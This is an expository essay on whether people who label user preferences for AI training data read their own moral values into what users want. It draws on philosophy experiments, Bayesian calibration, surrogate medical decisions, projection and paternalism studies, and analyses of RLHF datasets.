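In the experiment where participants learned that John was good or evil "deep down", their ratings of whether he valued racial discrimination changed only slightly. This fits theSview that the concept of valuing has a moral component better than it fits charity or a good true self, because discrimination is equally bad whoever feels drawn to it. But the sample was small, and Newman and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between valuing, happiness, weakness of will and blame. The result doesn't strongly favour any explanation.

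People more readily see intention behind the chairman's bad act than behind his good one, which is hard to explain if they simply read others in a good light. Newman and colleagues suggest that people can attribute bad attitudes to someone while still believing in a better self underneath. A red-teamer might therefore conclude that a user intended harm but didn't really want it. If so, raters' disapproval could push their answers in opposite directions depending on whether they are told to judge what a user intends or what she really wants.

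Another, simpler reason people hesitate to say that someone "values" discrimination may be that the word can sound like approval. Kauppinen doubted that this explains the results. He expected the asymmetry to remain even if researchers first reminded participants that Hitler valued terrible things, but he did not test this.

If Knobe and Roedder are right, a person who says that B "values" supporting her parents may be using the word correctly. But the label could still be wrong for a developer who wants to know what B endorses on reflection, because that is a question about B's mind, whatever "value" ordinarily means.

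### Approval as a guess about what people value

Kauppinen also gives a practical reason to assume that people value the good. Almost anyone you meet knows that it is wrong to kick a man on the ground and good to keep a promise. "Given the odds", he argues, we do better to assume this than the opposite. This is the strongest defence of a rater who lets her own approval influence her answer. She usually knows very little about the user and has to assume something, and most people do value decent things.

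Probability theory makes the defence more exact. A rater begins with a *prior*, her estimate before she reads what the user wrote, and then adjusts it for the strength of the evidence:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose that, among users torn between these two uses of a bonus, 80% would on reflection put their parents first. Before a rater reads B's message, the odds are then 4 to 1 for parents. Suppose also that someone who really wants to travel is three times as likely to write that message as someone who really wants to support her parents. After reading it, the rater should put the odds at 4 to 3 for parents, a 57% chance. If she has to choose, she should choose "parents", even though the message itself is evidence for travel. If only half of such users would put their parents first, the odds after reading are 1 to 3 for parents, a 25% chance,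 and the rater should choose "travel".

User A's message is the reverse of B's, so it favours parents by 3 to 1. The table shows the probability that each woman really wants to support her parents, under three priors.

| Share of such users who put parents first | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 57% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 20% | 43% | 8% |

A rater who starts from 80% would label both women "parents", and so would a rater with the moral asymmetry. If 80% is the right figure, the first rater has made no error. Moral asymmetry shows that raters treat equally strong evidence differently, which anyone should do when one conclusion was more likely to begin with. It therefore doesn't prove on its own that raters misread users.

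The size of the adjustment depends on how much the user has said. If B had written that she had thought about it for weeks and was sure she wanted to travel, her message might favour travel by 20 to 1. The probability of "parents" would then fall from a prior of 80% to 17%. A user who typed only "help me plan what to do with my bonus" would give the rater no evidence either way, so the answer would depend entirely on the prior.

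The rater also needs to know how many people in B's position would put their parents first. Perhaps 80% of people value supporting their parents, but the number who would put them first could be much smaller, because many of those people value travel too and B can't pay for both. Kauppinen's argument also applies less well to B than to George. A charitable reader wants to avoid seeing George as a racist or a lunatic, but preferring travel wouldn't make B either one, so charity gives the rater little reason to think she wants something other than what she wrote.

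There is also some reason to doubt that people use their approval as a careful estimate of what others value. In the published replication of the true-self studies, Lee and Feldman compared participants' judgments about the true self with what participants saw as the social norm. The two were only weakly related, with most correlations between .07 and .21 in one study and all between .10 and .30 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. Misanthropes also saw others' true selves as good, although they expected people who had reformed to relapse. These results suggest that judgments about the true self don't rest only on a sober guess about how people usually are, although someone can believe that people have good values and seldom live up to them.

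Researchers can separate a prior from a bias by measuring the prior. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) did this for judgments about scientific hypotheses in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*. They found that people judged explanations differently when a hypothesis was morally offensive, even after accounting for how likely participants already thought it was. A financial incentive to be accurate did not remove the bias. Because the study tested judgments about hypotheses rather than people, it is weak evidence about how raters interpret users, but it does show that moral disapproval can influence a judgment in ways that prior beliefs don't explain.

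### Checking the guess against what users say

Whether a rater has made a mistake depends on her *calibration*, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Suppose 1,000 users wrote much the same message as B, and a rater gives each of them a 57% chance of putting their parents first. She is well calibrated if about 570 of them, after time to think, say they would put their parents first. If only 250 do, she has misjudged them, even if her starting point seemed reasonable.

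The comparison should be among users who gave similar evidence. A rater who ignored every message and always answered "80% parents" could be well calibrated across all users torn between the two, because 80% of them do put their parents first. But she would be far too confident that users like B put their parents first, and not confident enough that users like A do. Checking the two groups separately would show this.

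Users' answers are also imperfect evidence of what they would endorse on reflection, since people can deceive themselves or give the answer that sounds better. But those answers are still the most direct evidence, and a rater who wants to overrule them needs a better reason than her own approval of a different answer.

Even a well-calibrated rater loses information when she has to give a single answer. If she labels all 1,000 users "parents", she will be wrong about roughly 430 of them, all of whom wanted to travel. Each label is her best guess, but together they make it look as if nobody in B's position wants to travel.

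### When raters start from opposite priors

The defence works best for values nearly everyone shares. It is much weaker where people disagree about what is good, as Knobe and Roedder's story about Susan shows. Susan grew up religious but became an atheist at college. She now believes premarital sex is acceptable and wants to have it with her future husband, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. According to Kauppinen, members of a Mormon Bible study group said that Susan valued refraining from premarital sex, but people in a Manhattan park, who saw refraining as neither good nor bad, did not.

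Kauppinen explains both groups' answers as charitable interpretation. The park-goers probably assumed that Susan had thought for herself at college and that her guilt was left over from childhood. The Mormons may have assumed that liberal professors and friends had influenced her, and that her guilt reflected what she cared about most. But he concedes in a footnote that the Mormon reading may need "some wishful thinking", because Susan's desires, her moral beliefs and her wish to lose the guilt all count against it. Since charity can explain opposite conclusions about the same woman, it can't show which group was right.

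Raters could disagree about B in the same way. A rater who thinks 80% of such users put their parents first will give B a 57% chance of wanting to support hers, while one who thinks 20% do will give her an 8% chance. Both have weighed her message correctly, but they are making different predictions about the same users, so at least one of them must be miscalibrated. They can't find out which by thinking harder about what is good.

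Raters need to know how common a value is among the users, not among themselves or their friends. A Mormon rater might judge very well what other Mormons would endorse but do much worse with secular users, and the reverse could be true of a rater from Manhattan. Agreement between raters doesn't solve this, because people from similar backgrounds may start from the same mistaken prior.

### Raters who feel pulled both ways

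The rater may also hold two opinions about B at once, feeling both that B really wants to travel and that B really wants to support her parents. Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that individuals often have conflicting intuitions like these about old philosophical problems. When half the participants in an experiment choose one answer and half choose the other, Knobe thinks that in many cases most of them have both intuitions and then have to pick one.

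Some of his best evidence comes from studies that let people express two seemingly conflicting views. In one puzzle, a ship's owner gradually replaces every plank, stores the old ones and later builds a second ship from them. When researchers in 22 countries made people choose which ship was the original, each answer was common in almost every sample. In a later study that also offered "both" and "neither", most participants chose "both". In a study of free will, most participants agreed with two sets of statements that philosophers regard as incompatible, and those who agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other.

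Knobe's closest example to judging a user is Phineas, a kind man who becomes cruel after a head injury. Participants tended to agree that in one sense the man after the accident is clearly still Phineas, but that ultimately he isn't truly Phineas at all. A rater could similarly accept that in one sense B wants to travel, but believe that deep down B wants something else. If the form allows only one answer, it records which sense the rater settled on, but not that the rater saw both. Two raters who give opposite labels might then have much the same view of B and differ only in how they resolve the conflict.

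How raters resolve it may have little to do with B. In an experiment on legal rules, participants judged cases where someone had broken the wording of a rule but not its purpose. When they could win money by matching another participant's answer, they moved toward the literal reading, probably because they expected others to choose it. Developers who reward raters for agreeing could similarly draw divided raters toward whichever answer seems most obvious. That answer could be the literal request, but among raters with similar morals it could also be the desire they all approve of.

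Knobe limits his claim to long-standing philosophical debates and calls the evidence for it "moderate". He did not study raters or judgments about what someone values, so most raters may still have a single clear view of B. But his argument gives developers a reason not to treat a forced choice as a complete record of what a rater thinks. It also complicates the use of probabilities, because a rater who says "both" may be quite sure that B has two real desires, rather than unsure which one is real.

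## Do people who choose for others put their own preferences in their place?

Jim and Susan are fictional, so nobody can check a guess about them. But researchers have compared guesses about real people with those people's own answers, in medicine and in studies of couples and strangers. They have also observed people deciding what a stranger is allowed to choose. None of the participants were AI raters and few of the choices were moral, so the results mostly concern projection, in which people assume that others share their preferences.

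### Relatives who predict a patient's choice

When a patient can no longer speak for herself, doctors often rely on a relative or other surrogate. Under a standard called substituted judgment, the surrogate should decide as the patient would have. This resembles a rater's instruction to infer what the user meant, except that a relative has usually known the patient for years.

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether her surrogate got it right, so they use hypothetical cases. They describe a situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and ask a patient which treatments she would want. Separately, they ask her surrogate to predict her answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007),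 and more than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment the patient would need to stay alive.

Surrogates are usually right more often than wrong. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of research on planning for dementia care, reports agreement between surrogates and patients ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. But a surrogate can score well without knowing much about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), which tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs on four stroke scenarios, surrogates predicted 76.5% of patients' choices correctly. In the first scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

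The same study also measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Across the four scenarios, kappa ranged from -0.02 to 0.18. These low values show why a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of insight. They don't prove that the surrogates knew nothing about the patients, because kappa tends to be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

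Talking beforehand doesn't reliably make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites earlier research in which conversations about end-of-life care between couples and within families made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, but may not have made them much more accurate. Some older, smaller studies in the dementia review were more encouraging. In one, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher.

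It is harder to tell whether surrogates' mistakes lean toward their own wishes. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would decide. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they themselves would. Older adults gave a similar account in interviews for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020). One said she had given the same answers for her partner as for herself because "that's how he would feel".

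Couples often agree, so a wife who would refuse a ventilator can correctly predict her husband's refusal by thinking about what she would want. This method fails when their preferences differ. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, suggest that surrogates' predictions may draw more on a shared background than on knowledge of the patient.

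Some surrogates also aren't trying to predict what the patient would want. Researchers have proposed algorithms that would help surrogates by estimating an incapacitated patient's preferences. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 supported the idea. The other five said they would not use such a tool because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. If one of these five chose a treatment the patient would have refused, the surrogate might still have understood the patient's wishes. Similarly, a rater who goes by what is good for the user could choose a response the user doesn't want, even while understanding what the user wants.

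### Whose answers do the guesses resemble?

Researchers need the guesses, the other person's answers and the guesser's own answers to distinguish projection from real agreement. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports a series of experiments that collected all three from couples and from strangers who had just had a short conversation. Participants predicted how the other person would rate things such as films, jokes and works of art, and also gave their own ratings. The table covers participants who could guess however they liked. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

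| What participants predicted | Correlation with the other person's answers | Correlation with the guesser's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers: films | .40 | .44 |
| Strangers: jokes | .16 | .31 |
| Strangers: comic dating videos | .19 | .29 |
| Strangers: art | .35 | .52 |
| Strangers: opinions | .07 | .19 |
| Couples: activities, first experiment | .64 | .45 |
| Couples: activities, second experiment | .68 | .38 |
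| Couples: opinions, first experiment | .48 | .57 |
| Couples: opinions, second experiment | .33 | .36 |

In all five experiments with strangers, guesses resembled the guesser's own answers more than the other person's actual answers, though only slightly for films. Couples did much better at predicting which activities their partners enjoyed, probably because they had seen each other do them. They were less successful with opinions, which they may never have discussed. Each group had only about 40 people, so any single difference could easily be due to chance, but the pattern among strangers is consistent.

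Most of these preferences, such as liking a particular painting, have no moral content. The opinions were more mixed, ranging from whether someone would like to spend a year in London or Paris to whether police should use whatever force is necessary to maintain order. Eyal and colleagues did not analyse the moral opinions separately in these comparisons.

### Imagining compared with asking

People often try to avoid projection by imagining the other person's perspective, but this did not make their guesses more accurate in experiments by Eyal and colleagues. About two-thirds of the 336 people the researchers surveyed expected it to. In 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions, smiles or honesty from pictures and videos. Those told to take the stranger's perspective were slightly less accurate than the others, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In nine further experiments,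 mostly with couples and recent acquaintances, the same instruction reduced accuracy slightly on one measure and made no significant difference on two others.

The participants were trying to see things from the other side. They took longer over the picture and video tests and said they had made more effort. They also became less self-centred in a separate test of whether they could set aside facts that another person didn't know. But moving away from your own view only helps if the other person disagrees with you and you have something better to replace it with. The researchers cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouses agreed with them completely.

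For the last experiment, the team recruited 104 couples. One partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number she thought she got right |
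|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all of them | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Even predictors who asked their partners about everything were exactly right less than half the time, because they still had to turn a spoken answer into a number. Their guesses were off by an average of 0.88 points, compared with 1.46 for people given no special strategy and 1.71 for those who imagined their partner's day. There were only about 20 couples in each group, but the advantage of asking was large. Predictors in every group were far too confident, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. So a rater's certainty about what a user wants may not be a good reason to trust her label.

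Asking improved accuracy only on the statements the couple had discussed. This may help explain why family conversations about end-of-life care have mixed results, since a relative can know a patient's general outlook without knowing whether she would accept a ventilator for a month.

Those who asked about every statement also made guesses that were closer to their own opinions, with a correlation of .53 compared with .35 in the group with no special strategy. Presumably they learned that they and their partners agreed more than they had thought. A researcher who compared raters' labels only with the raters' own preferences could therefore mistake better understanding for projection, and would also need the user's answer to tell the two apart.

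### Deciding what a stranger may choose

A rater who ranks two replies isn't only predicting what the user wants. She also influences what users will get, which makes her a little like the participants in a German experiment on paternalism, the practice of limiting people's choices for their own good. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, recruited 303 people in Cologne as "choice architects". The architects decided which of three payments a later participant, the chooser, would be able to pick. One set of options was:

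- nothing today and €15 in six months;
- €2 today and €12 in six months;
- €4 today and €2 in six months.

Taking more money now meant getting less overall. Architects had to leave at least one option available but could remove any others. They could also give advice without removing anything, by writing the chooser a message or marking an option with a warning. The architects' pay did not depend on what they did.

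Architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time. In about two-thirds of the cases where they removed an option, they said this made the chooser better off, and in about a quarter they said it made the chooser worse off. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself". But 38% of architects never removed an option.

Ambuehl and colleagues considered two ways architects might draw on their own lives. Architects who struggle with temptation might restrict others because they assume others struggle too. If so, the least patient architects should have been the strictest. Or architects might apply their own ideals to other people, in which case the most patient should have been the strictest. Several days before the task, the team had asked architects how long they would wait for a larger payment, to measure their patience. These questions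 looked different from the task, which made it harder for architects to copy their own answers.

Among choice architects who ever removed options, the most patient let choosers take about €1.04 less immediately than the least patient did, when the largest possible difference was €5. Participants' views on Swiss taxes, which as German residents they would not normally pay, followed a similar pattern. Smokers were less keen on higher tobacco taxes than non-smokers, and frequent binge drinkers were less keen on higher alcohol taxes.

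The team later made architects pick a single option for the chooser. The gap between the least and most patient architects grew to about €1.59, and it was almost the same (€1.66) when the analysis included the architects who had never removed anything. Those architects also had views about what was best for a stranger, and their views followed their own preferences just as closely, but they had declined to impose them when they had the choice. Raters who compare two replies often have to pick one, so a rater who believes in leaving users alone might still favour the reply she would want for herself.

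The architects' behaviour came partly from wrongly assuming that other people were like them. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more right away than the most patient architects expected. As a result, patient architects were more likely to underestimate how many people their limits would affect. Among architects who restricted choices, 30% of the most patient quarter made this mistake, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling architects how others had chosen did not reduce their tendency to assume that people were like them.

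Architects did pay some attention to what choosers said about themselves. In one part of the experiment, each chooser picked a self-description, such as being impatient and happy about it, or being impatient and often regretting it. This comes close to reflective endorsement, because it shows whether choosers approve of their own impatience. Architects let the happy choosers take about €0.31 more right away than the regretful ones. But they still restricted the happy choosers, and the link between architects' own patience and their restrictions remained even with this information.

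### What carries over to raters

The architects were deciding for strangers and had nothing to gain, so they give the best reason to think that raters might put their own preferences in a user's place. But like relatives making medical decisions, the architects knew that a real person might have to live with the result. A rater seldom sees what happens to a user, which could make her less protective or just less careful, and these studies don't show which.

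Raters also know much less about the user than a relative knows about a patient. The evidence is mixed on whether this increases projection. When Eyal and colleagues had the same kind of participants predict the opinions of both partners and strangers, their guesses about strangers were less accurate but also less like their own opinions. They may have realised that a stranger could think anything. But they relied heavily on their own taste when predicting opinions about art.

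A user's message can include things a rater couldn't learn from small talk. If B writes that she has thought about the money and wants to travel, the rater doesn't have to guess what she wants. A rater who still prefers the reply about her parents would be overriding her stated wish, more like a choice architect who limits the options of someone happy to be impatient than like a relative guessing whether a patient would want a ventilator.

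### Evidence that would point to morality

The Cologne experiment comes closest to a moral case, because many people admire patience and one architect wrote "Patience is a virtue" to a chooser. But the team's description of someone who applies her own ideals to others fits two kinds of people, who would both restrict the same options. One thinks the chooser shares her values, which is projection. The other knows the chooser may not share them and thinks the chooser is wrong, which is closer to a moral judgment.

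In another version of the task, the team replaced the delayed payment with an immediate one in an experimental currency, whose value only the chooser knew, so architects had no impatience to disapprove of. They removed options and called it helpful in 12% of rounds, compared with 26% in the main version. Disapproval is a plausible reason for the difference, but the change also made the architects' own patience irrelevant, so they had less to project onto the chooser.

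The one faint clue in the medical research is a 1994 study of 50 pairs, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, in which not going to church was associated with higher surrogate accuracy. Religious belief could have affected how surrogates read patients' wishes, but so could many other things, and the association doesn't show in which direction surrogates erred.

Stronger evidence of moral asymmetry would have to come from raters who admire filial duty but would spend the money on travel themselves. If, when judging what each woman endorses, they tended to get A right and B wrong by more than a reasonable prior could explain, the more likely cause would be their moral approval. The opposite pattern would more likely come from their own wish to travel.

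## Does the tendency show up in the data used to train AI assistants?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether raters assume users want what the raters themselves approve of. Recent computer-science papers are the most likely place to find such a test, but they don't seem to include an experiment in which raters with known moral views judged what real users wanted and researchers then asked the users whether those judgments were right. Researchers in another field may have run such a study, or a developer may have run one and kept it private.

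A direct test would need to record what the user says she wants, what the rater thinks is right, and what the rater would want for herself. Existing studies tend to record at most one of these. Several show that outsiders often misjudge people, and others show that raters' outlooks affect their labels. But those findings come from different studies, so they don't show that raters misjudge users toward their own morals.

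### Outsiders labelling other people's feelings

Researchers can check outsiders' guesses about a person's emotions against that person's own report. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload posts they had written in the past year and mark which emotions each one expressed, using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six paid strangers then chose from the same list for each of the 729 posts.

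The strangers' labels matched the authors' poorly. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for strangers and the study's language models together. Averaged across emotions, strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the author picked 29% of the emotions the author had marked, and 38% of the emotions they picked matched the author's. Strangers who differed from the author on at least two of those traits did slightly worse, at 24% and 36%. Some of the mismatch comes from the long list of emotions, because two people can choose "grief" and "sadness" for the same feeling.

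Projection could explain why similar strangers did better. People who assume that an author feels as they would are right more often when the author resembles them. But shared slang or experience would have the same effect, and Li and colleagues grouped the strangers by demographics, not by moral outlook.

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, studied a setting closer to an AI assistant. They collected 2,148 customer-service chats from 179 people who believed they were writing to an automated agent, although a human operator typed every reply. Participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation. Their labels differed notably from those of outsiders, and matched best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger. Desire was not among the best-matched categories, although it was one of the two most common emotions after neutral. This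 might be a warning against inferring what users want from their messages, though the desire someone expresses in a complaint about a flight is very different from what they value.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers chatted with a language model and rated how much they liked the conversation. Three other workers then read each of 96 transcripts and rated it "as if they were the users", an instruction much like a preference rater's. In one conversation, a user who was excited about moving house gave the chat 1 out of 5, while the outside raters' average was 3.67. The user may have disliked the system's way of talking, since they gave it 4 for empathy and 5 for consistency but 1 for similarity to their own style. The outside raters' average for that similarity was also 3.67.

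Across the whole dataset, users who found the system's style similar to their own tended to like the conversation, with correlations of 0.75 for chats about personal experiences and 0.67 for chats about factual topics. Outsiders' ratings of that similarity were only weakly related to what users liked. The outsiders also disagreed with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance) below 0.25 on every question.

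These studies give good reason to distrust third-party labels, but little reason to blame the errors on the labelers' morality in particular. Annoyance with an airline or enjoyment of a chat about pianos has hardly any moral content. The simplest explanation is that the text left out what the labelers needed to know.

### Guessing with and without the facts

Other studies give some idea of how much missing information matters. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) showed crowd workers the profile of a real survey respondent and asked which of two answers that person had given. The majority of three workers was right in 190 of 300 cases (63%), where random guessing would be right about half the time. When the workers were confident, they did a little better, at 30 of 42 (71%). Dong and colleagues point out that an accurate profile can still be useless for a particular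 question, since knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, is little help in guessing what she likes to drink.

People do much better when they know which value the user puts first. In a check for the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), participants learned what a user was trying to do and which of two values the user preferred, then predicted which option the user would choose. They were right in 182 of 200 trials (91%). The test's designers, rather than real users, set the right answers, so the result shows only that people can apply a stated value to a choice.

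It is also mild evidence against a very strong moral asymmetry. If people could hardly help reading their own values into others, they would have overridden the stated value more often. But the instructions told participants to note the preferred value and choose by it, whereas a rater reading user B's message about her bonus has to work out the value first. The test would also be harder to pass if participants disliked the values.

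Raters disagree more when they have to judge for a particular person. According to *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), two people agreed on the better reply 94% of the time for ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time for prompts tailored to a specific user. The sample was small and the 40% figure has a spread of 43 points either way, so the size of the drop means little. The paper suggests that agreement fell because the replies were longer, there were more personal requirements to track, and raters had to take the view of a user "whose preferences the annotator may not share". Only the last of these causes could involve projection or moral asymmetry.

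*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Raters chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, or marked them "about the same". Two raters gave the same answer 47% of the time (kappa 0.19), and 65% when ties were left out.

The low agreement among raters suggests that no shared moral reading dominated these tasks, since raters who read the same morality into every user would agree with one another. But most of these tasks didn't involve moral conflict, so the low agreement doesn't rule out a shared moral reading of requests that do.

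Some labels may not reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a classic 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues. Other people form a preference only when asked, based on whatever consideration comes to mind. Raters can also understand the question differently, so one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

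Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These raters' inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, whereas random noise would mostly have cancelled out.

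A researcher who finds a moral lean in rater labels should therefore ask whether the same raters would repeat those labels a month later. This check can reveal unreliable labels, but it can't show that consistent labels are correct. A rater who thinks every user in B's position wants to help her parents will give that answer every time, and the consistency will make it look more trustworthy. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about raters who consistently misunderstand a word in the question.

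### Raters' outlooks as predictors of their labels

An older and better-established finding is that raters' attitudes influence how they label offensive language. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) cites *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) among the studies in which raters with different social and political attitudes gave systematically different judgments. It also cites 2024 work by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues as evidence that cultural perspectives and moral intuitions influence judgments of harm.

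In this research, raters judge how bad something is, not what someone wanted. A rater who finds a joke offensive may understand perfectly what the joker wanted. Her label partly reflects her own reaction, which is often what developers want when they ask whether text is toxic. Such a label is closer to a moral penalty than to moral asymmetry.

More recent data on AI harm have the same limitation. In *PluriHarms* (2026), more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while raters who used social media more or had seen more toxic content online tended to give higher ones. The analysis accounted for differences between prompts, so these gaps don't simply reflect who saw which prompt. But politics is only a rough guide to someone's morals. And a rater might give a high harm rating because they object to the subject, expect serious consequences even from a well-meaning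 user, or think the user has bad intentions, and only the last of these involves a judgment about what the user wants.

The closest thing to a test of moral asymmetry is a study of social media posts, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,079 Americans each read 30 posts from X and rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Participants first learned what the values meant, and those who did badly on a test could not continue. Even so, two people's ratings of the same post had an average correlation of only .20. Epstein and colleagues chose a strict measure, which makes agreement look lower than another measure might, but they still concluded that many posts have no single correct label.

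For 8 of the 19 values, how far a participant held the value predicted whether she saw it in a post:

- dominance, resources and achievement;
- independence in thought and in action, which the list counts separately;
- stimulation;
- personal security and the security of society.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Projection seems a better description than moral asymmetry, because the list leaves out caring, tolerance and universal concern, the values most people would call moral. People may want dominance and wealth without thinking them especially good. With 19 values tested, one of the eight links could be due to chance, though probably not all of them.

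But the analysis could miss the asymmetry, because it detects only differences between participants. If nearly everyone admires caring, nearly everyone might see it too readily in other people's posts, and those who value it slightly more would not stand out. The stories about Jim had a similar problem, since almost every reader preferred equality to discrimination. At least participants disagreed more about caring than about most other values. A typical rating was 1.6 points from the average of the other participants' ratings, so they can't all have seen caring everywhere.

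The political results are also hard to explain simply. Republicans were more likely than others to see hedonism, the preservation of nature, humility, stimulation and independence in a post. Few people would call the first two conservative causes. Perhaps Republicans in this sample marked more values overall, or understood some of the labels differently.

This study differs from the work of AI raters in two more ways. Participants judged what a post expressed, not what its author wanted, and a sarcastic post can express a value that its author despises. Nobody checked their judgments with the authors, either. So the study supports the claim that people's own values affect which values they see in a text, but it doesn't show that the participants' judgments were wrong.

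### What preference data reward

The people who supply preference data may differ from the people an assistant later serves. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find which features of replies raters prefer without deciding in advance what to look for. They used a neural network to break the difference between each pair of replies into a few features, then had a language model describe each feature in words. They estimated how much more or less often raters chose a reply with each feature, after allowing for the reply's length.

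They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
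| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| PRISM | Answers a question about abortion with substantive information | +11 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

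On the website LMArena, visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. They vote against refusal more strongly than any other feature, often in favour of toxic content. The crowdworkers who supplied HH-RLHF, the preference data Anthropic collected in 2022, tended to favour replies that deflected violent or illegal requests.

The contrast can't show that hired raters misunderstand what users want, because the two groups were answering different questions about different requests. Anthropic's crowdworkers were judging harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A crowdworker could see that someone wants to break into a neighbour's house and still prefer the refusal, because she disapproves or because avoiding harm is part of her task. Movva and colleagues draw the more cautious conclusion that developers who mix such datasets, as many do, may be giving a model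 contradictory signals.

Many of these raters were judging what they themselves wanted, not what a stranger wanted. LMArena visitors vote on answers to their own questions. In PRISM, which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, and in Community Alignment, the raters started the conversations themselves. Because these raters are the users, they are right to assume that the user shares their values. Moral asymmetry can arise only when one person judges what another wants, as OpenAI's contractors did when they ranked answers to customers' prompts for InstructGPT. With first-party data, the difficulty arises later, when an assistant applies what it learned from one group of people to users who are unlike them.

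The Reddit dataset is different because readers vote on replies to someone else's post. They tend to favour informal language and jokes, both of which lose more often in HH-RLHF and PRISM. A joke may please readers more than it helps the person who asked for advice. If so, the voters are following their own taste instead of the asker's, but they aren't judging her morally.

The result for sustainability also counts against the crude version of the worry, that raters reward whatever sounds virtuous. Many people approve of eco-friendly living, yet replies that emphasised it lost far more often. Raters may have felt lectured or wanted something else from the conversation. They had started it themselves, so they would know what they wanted from it.

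Two results in the table suggest that raters might not reward an assistant for asking users A and B a clarifying question or laying out both plans. HH-RLHF raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, and Community Alignment raters were almost indifferent to answers that depended on the person's circumstances. If those preferences hold for requests like B's, raters would tend to reward a guess about what she wants, whatever their moral views.

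Movva and colleagues' method can't show why raters preferred a reply. It analyses the two replies without the request, partly because adding the request did not improve its predictions, so it can't directly represent what the user wanted. Raters can also express preferences only about differences between the replies they see. In PRISM, the replies came from 21 different models and varied mainly in tone and in willingness to answer at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote replies meant to reflect diverse values, and these varied more in substance. If both replies to B planned a trip, a rater's choice between them couldn't show whether the rater thought B really wanted to help her parents.

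Some Community Alignment raters wrote down why they chose a reply. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, about 60% matched at least one of the features that the method had picked out for that pair of replies, compared with 33% for features chosen at random. The explanations are often brief, and people are not very good at describing their own reasons, but they are among the few places where a rater might mention what she believed the user wanted.

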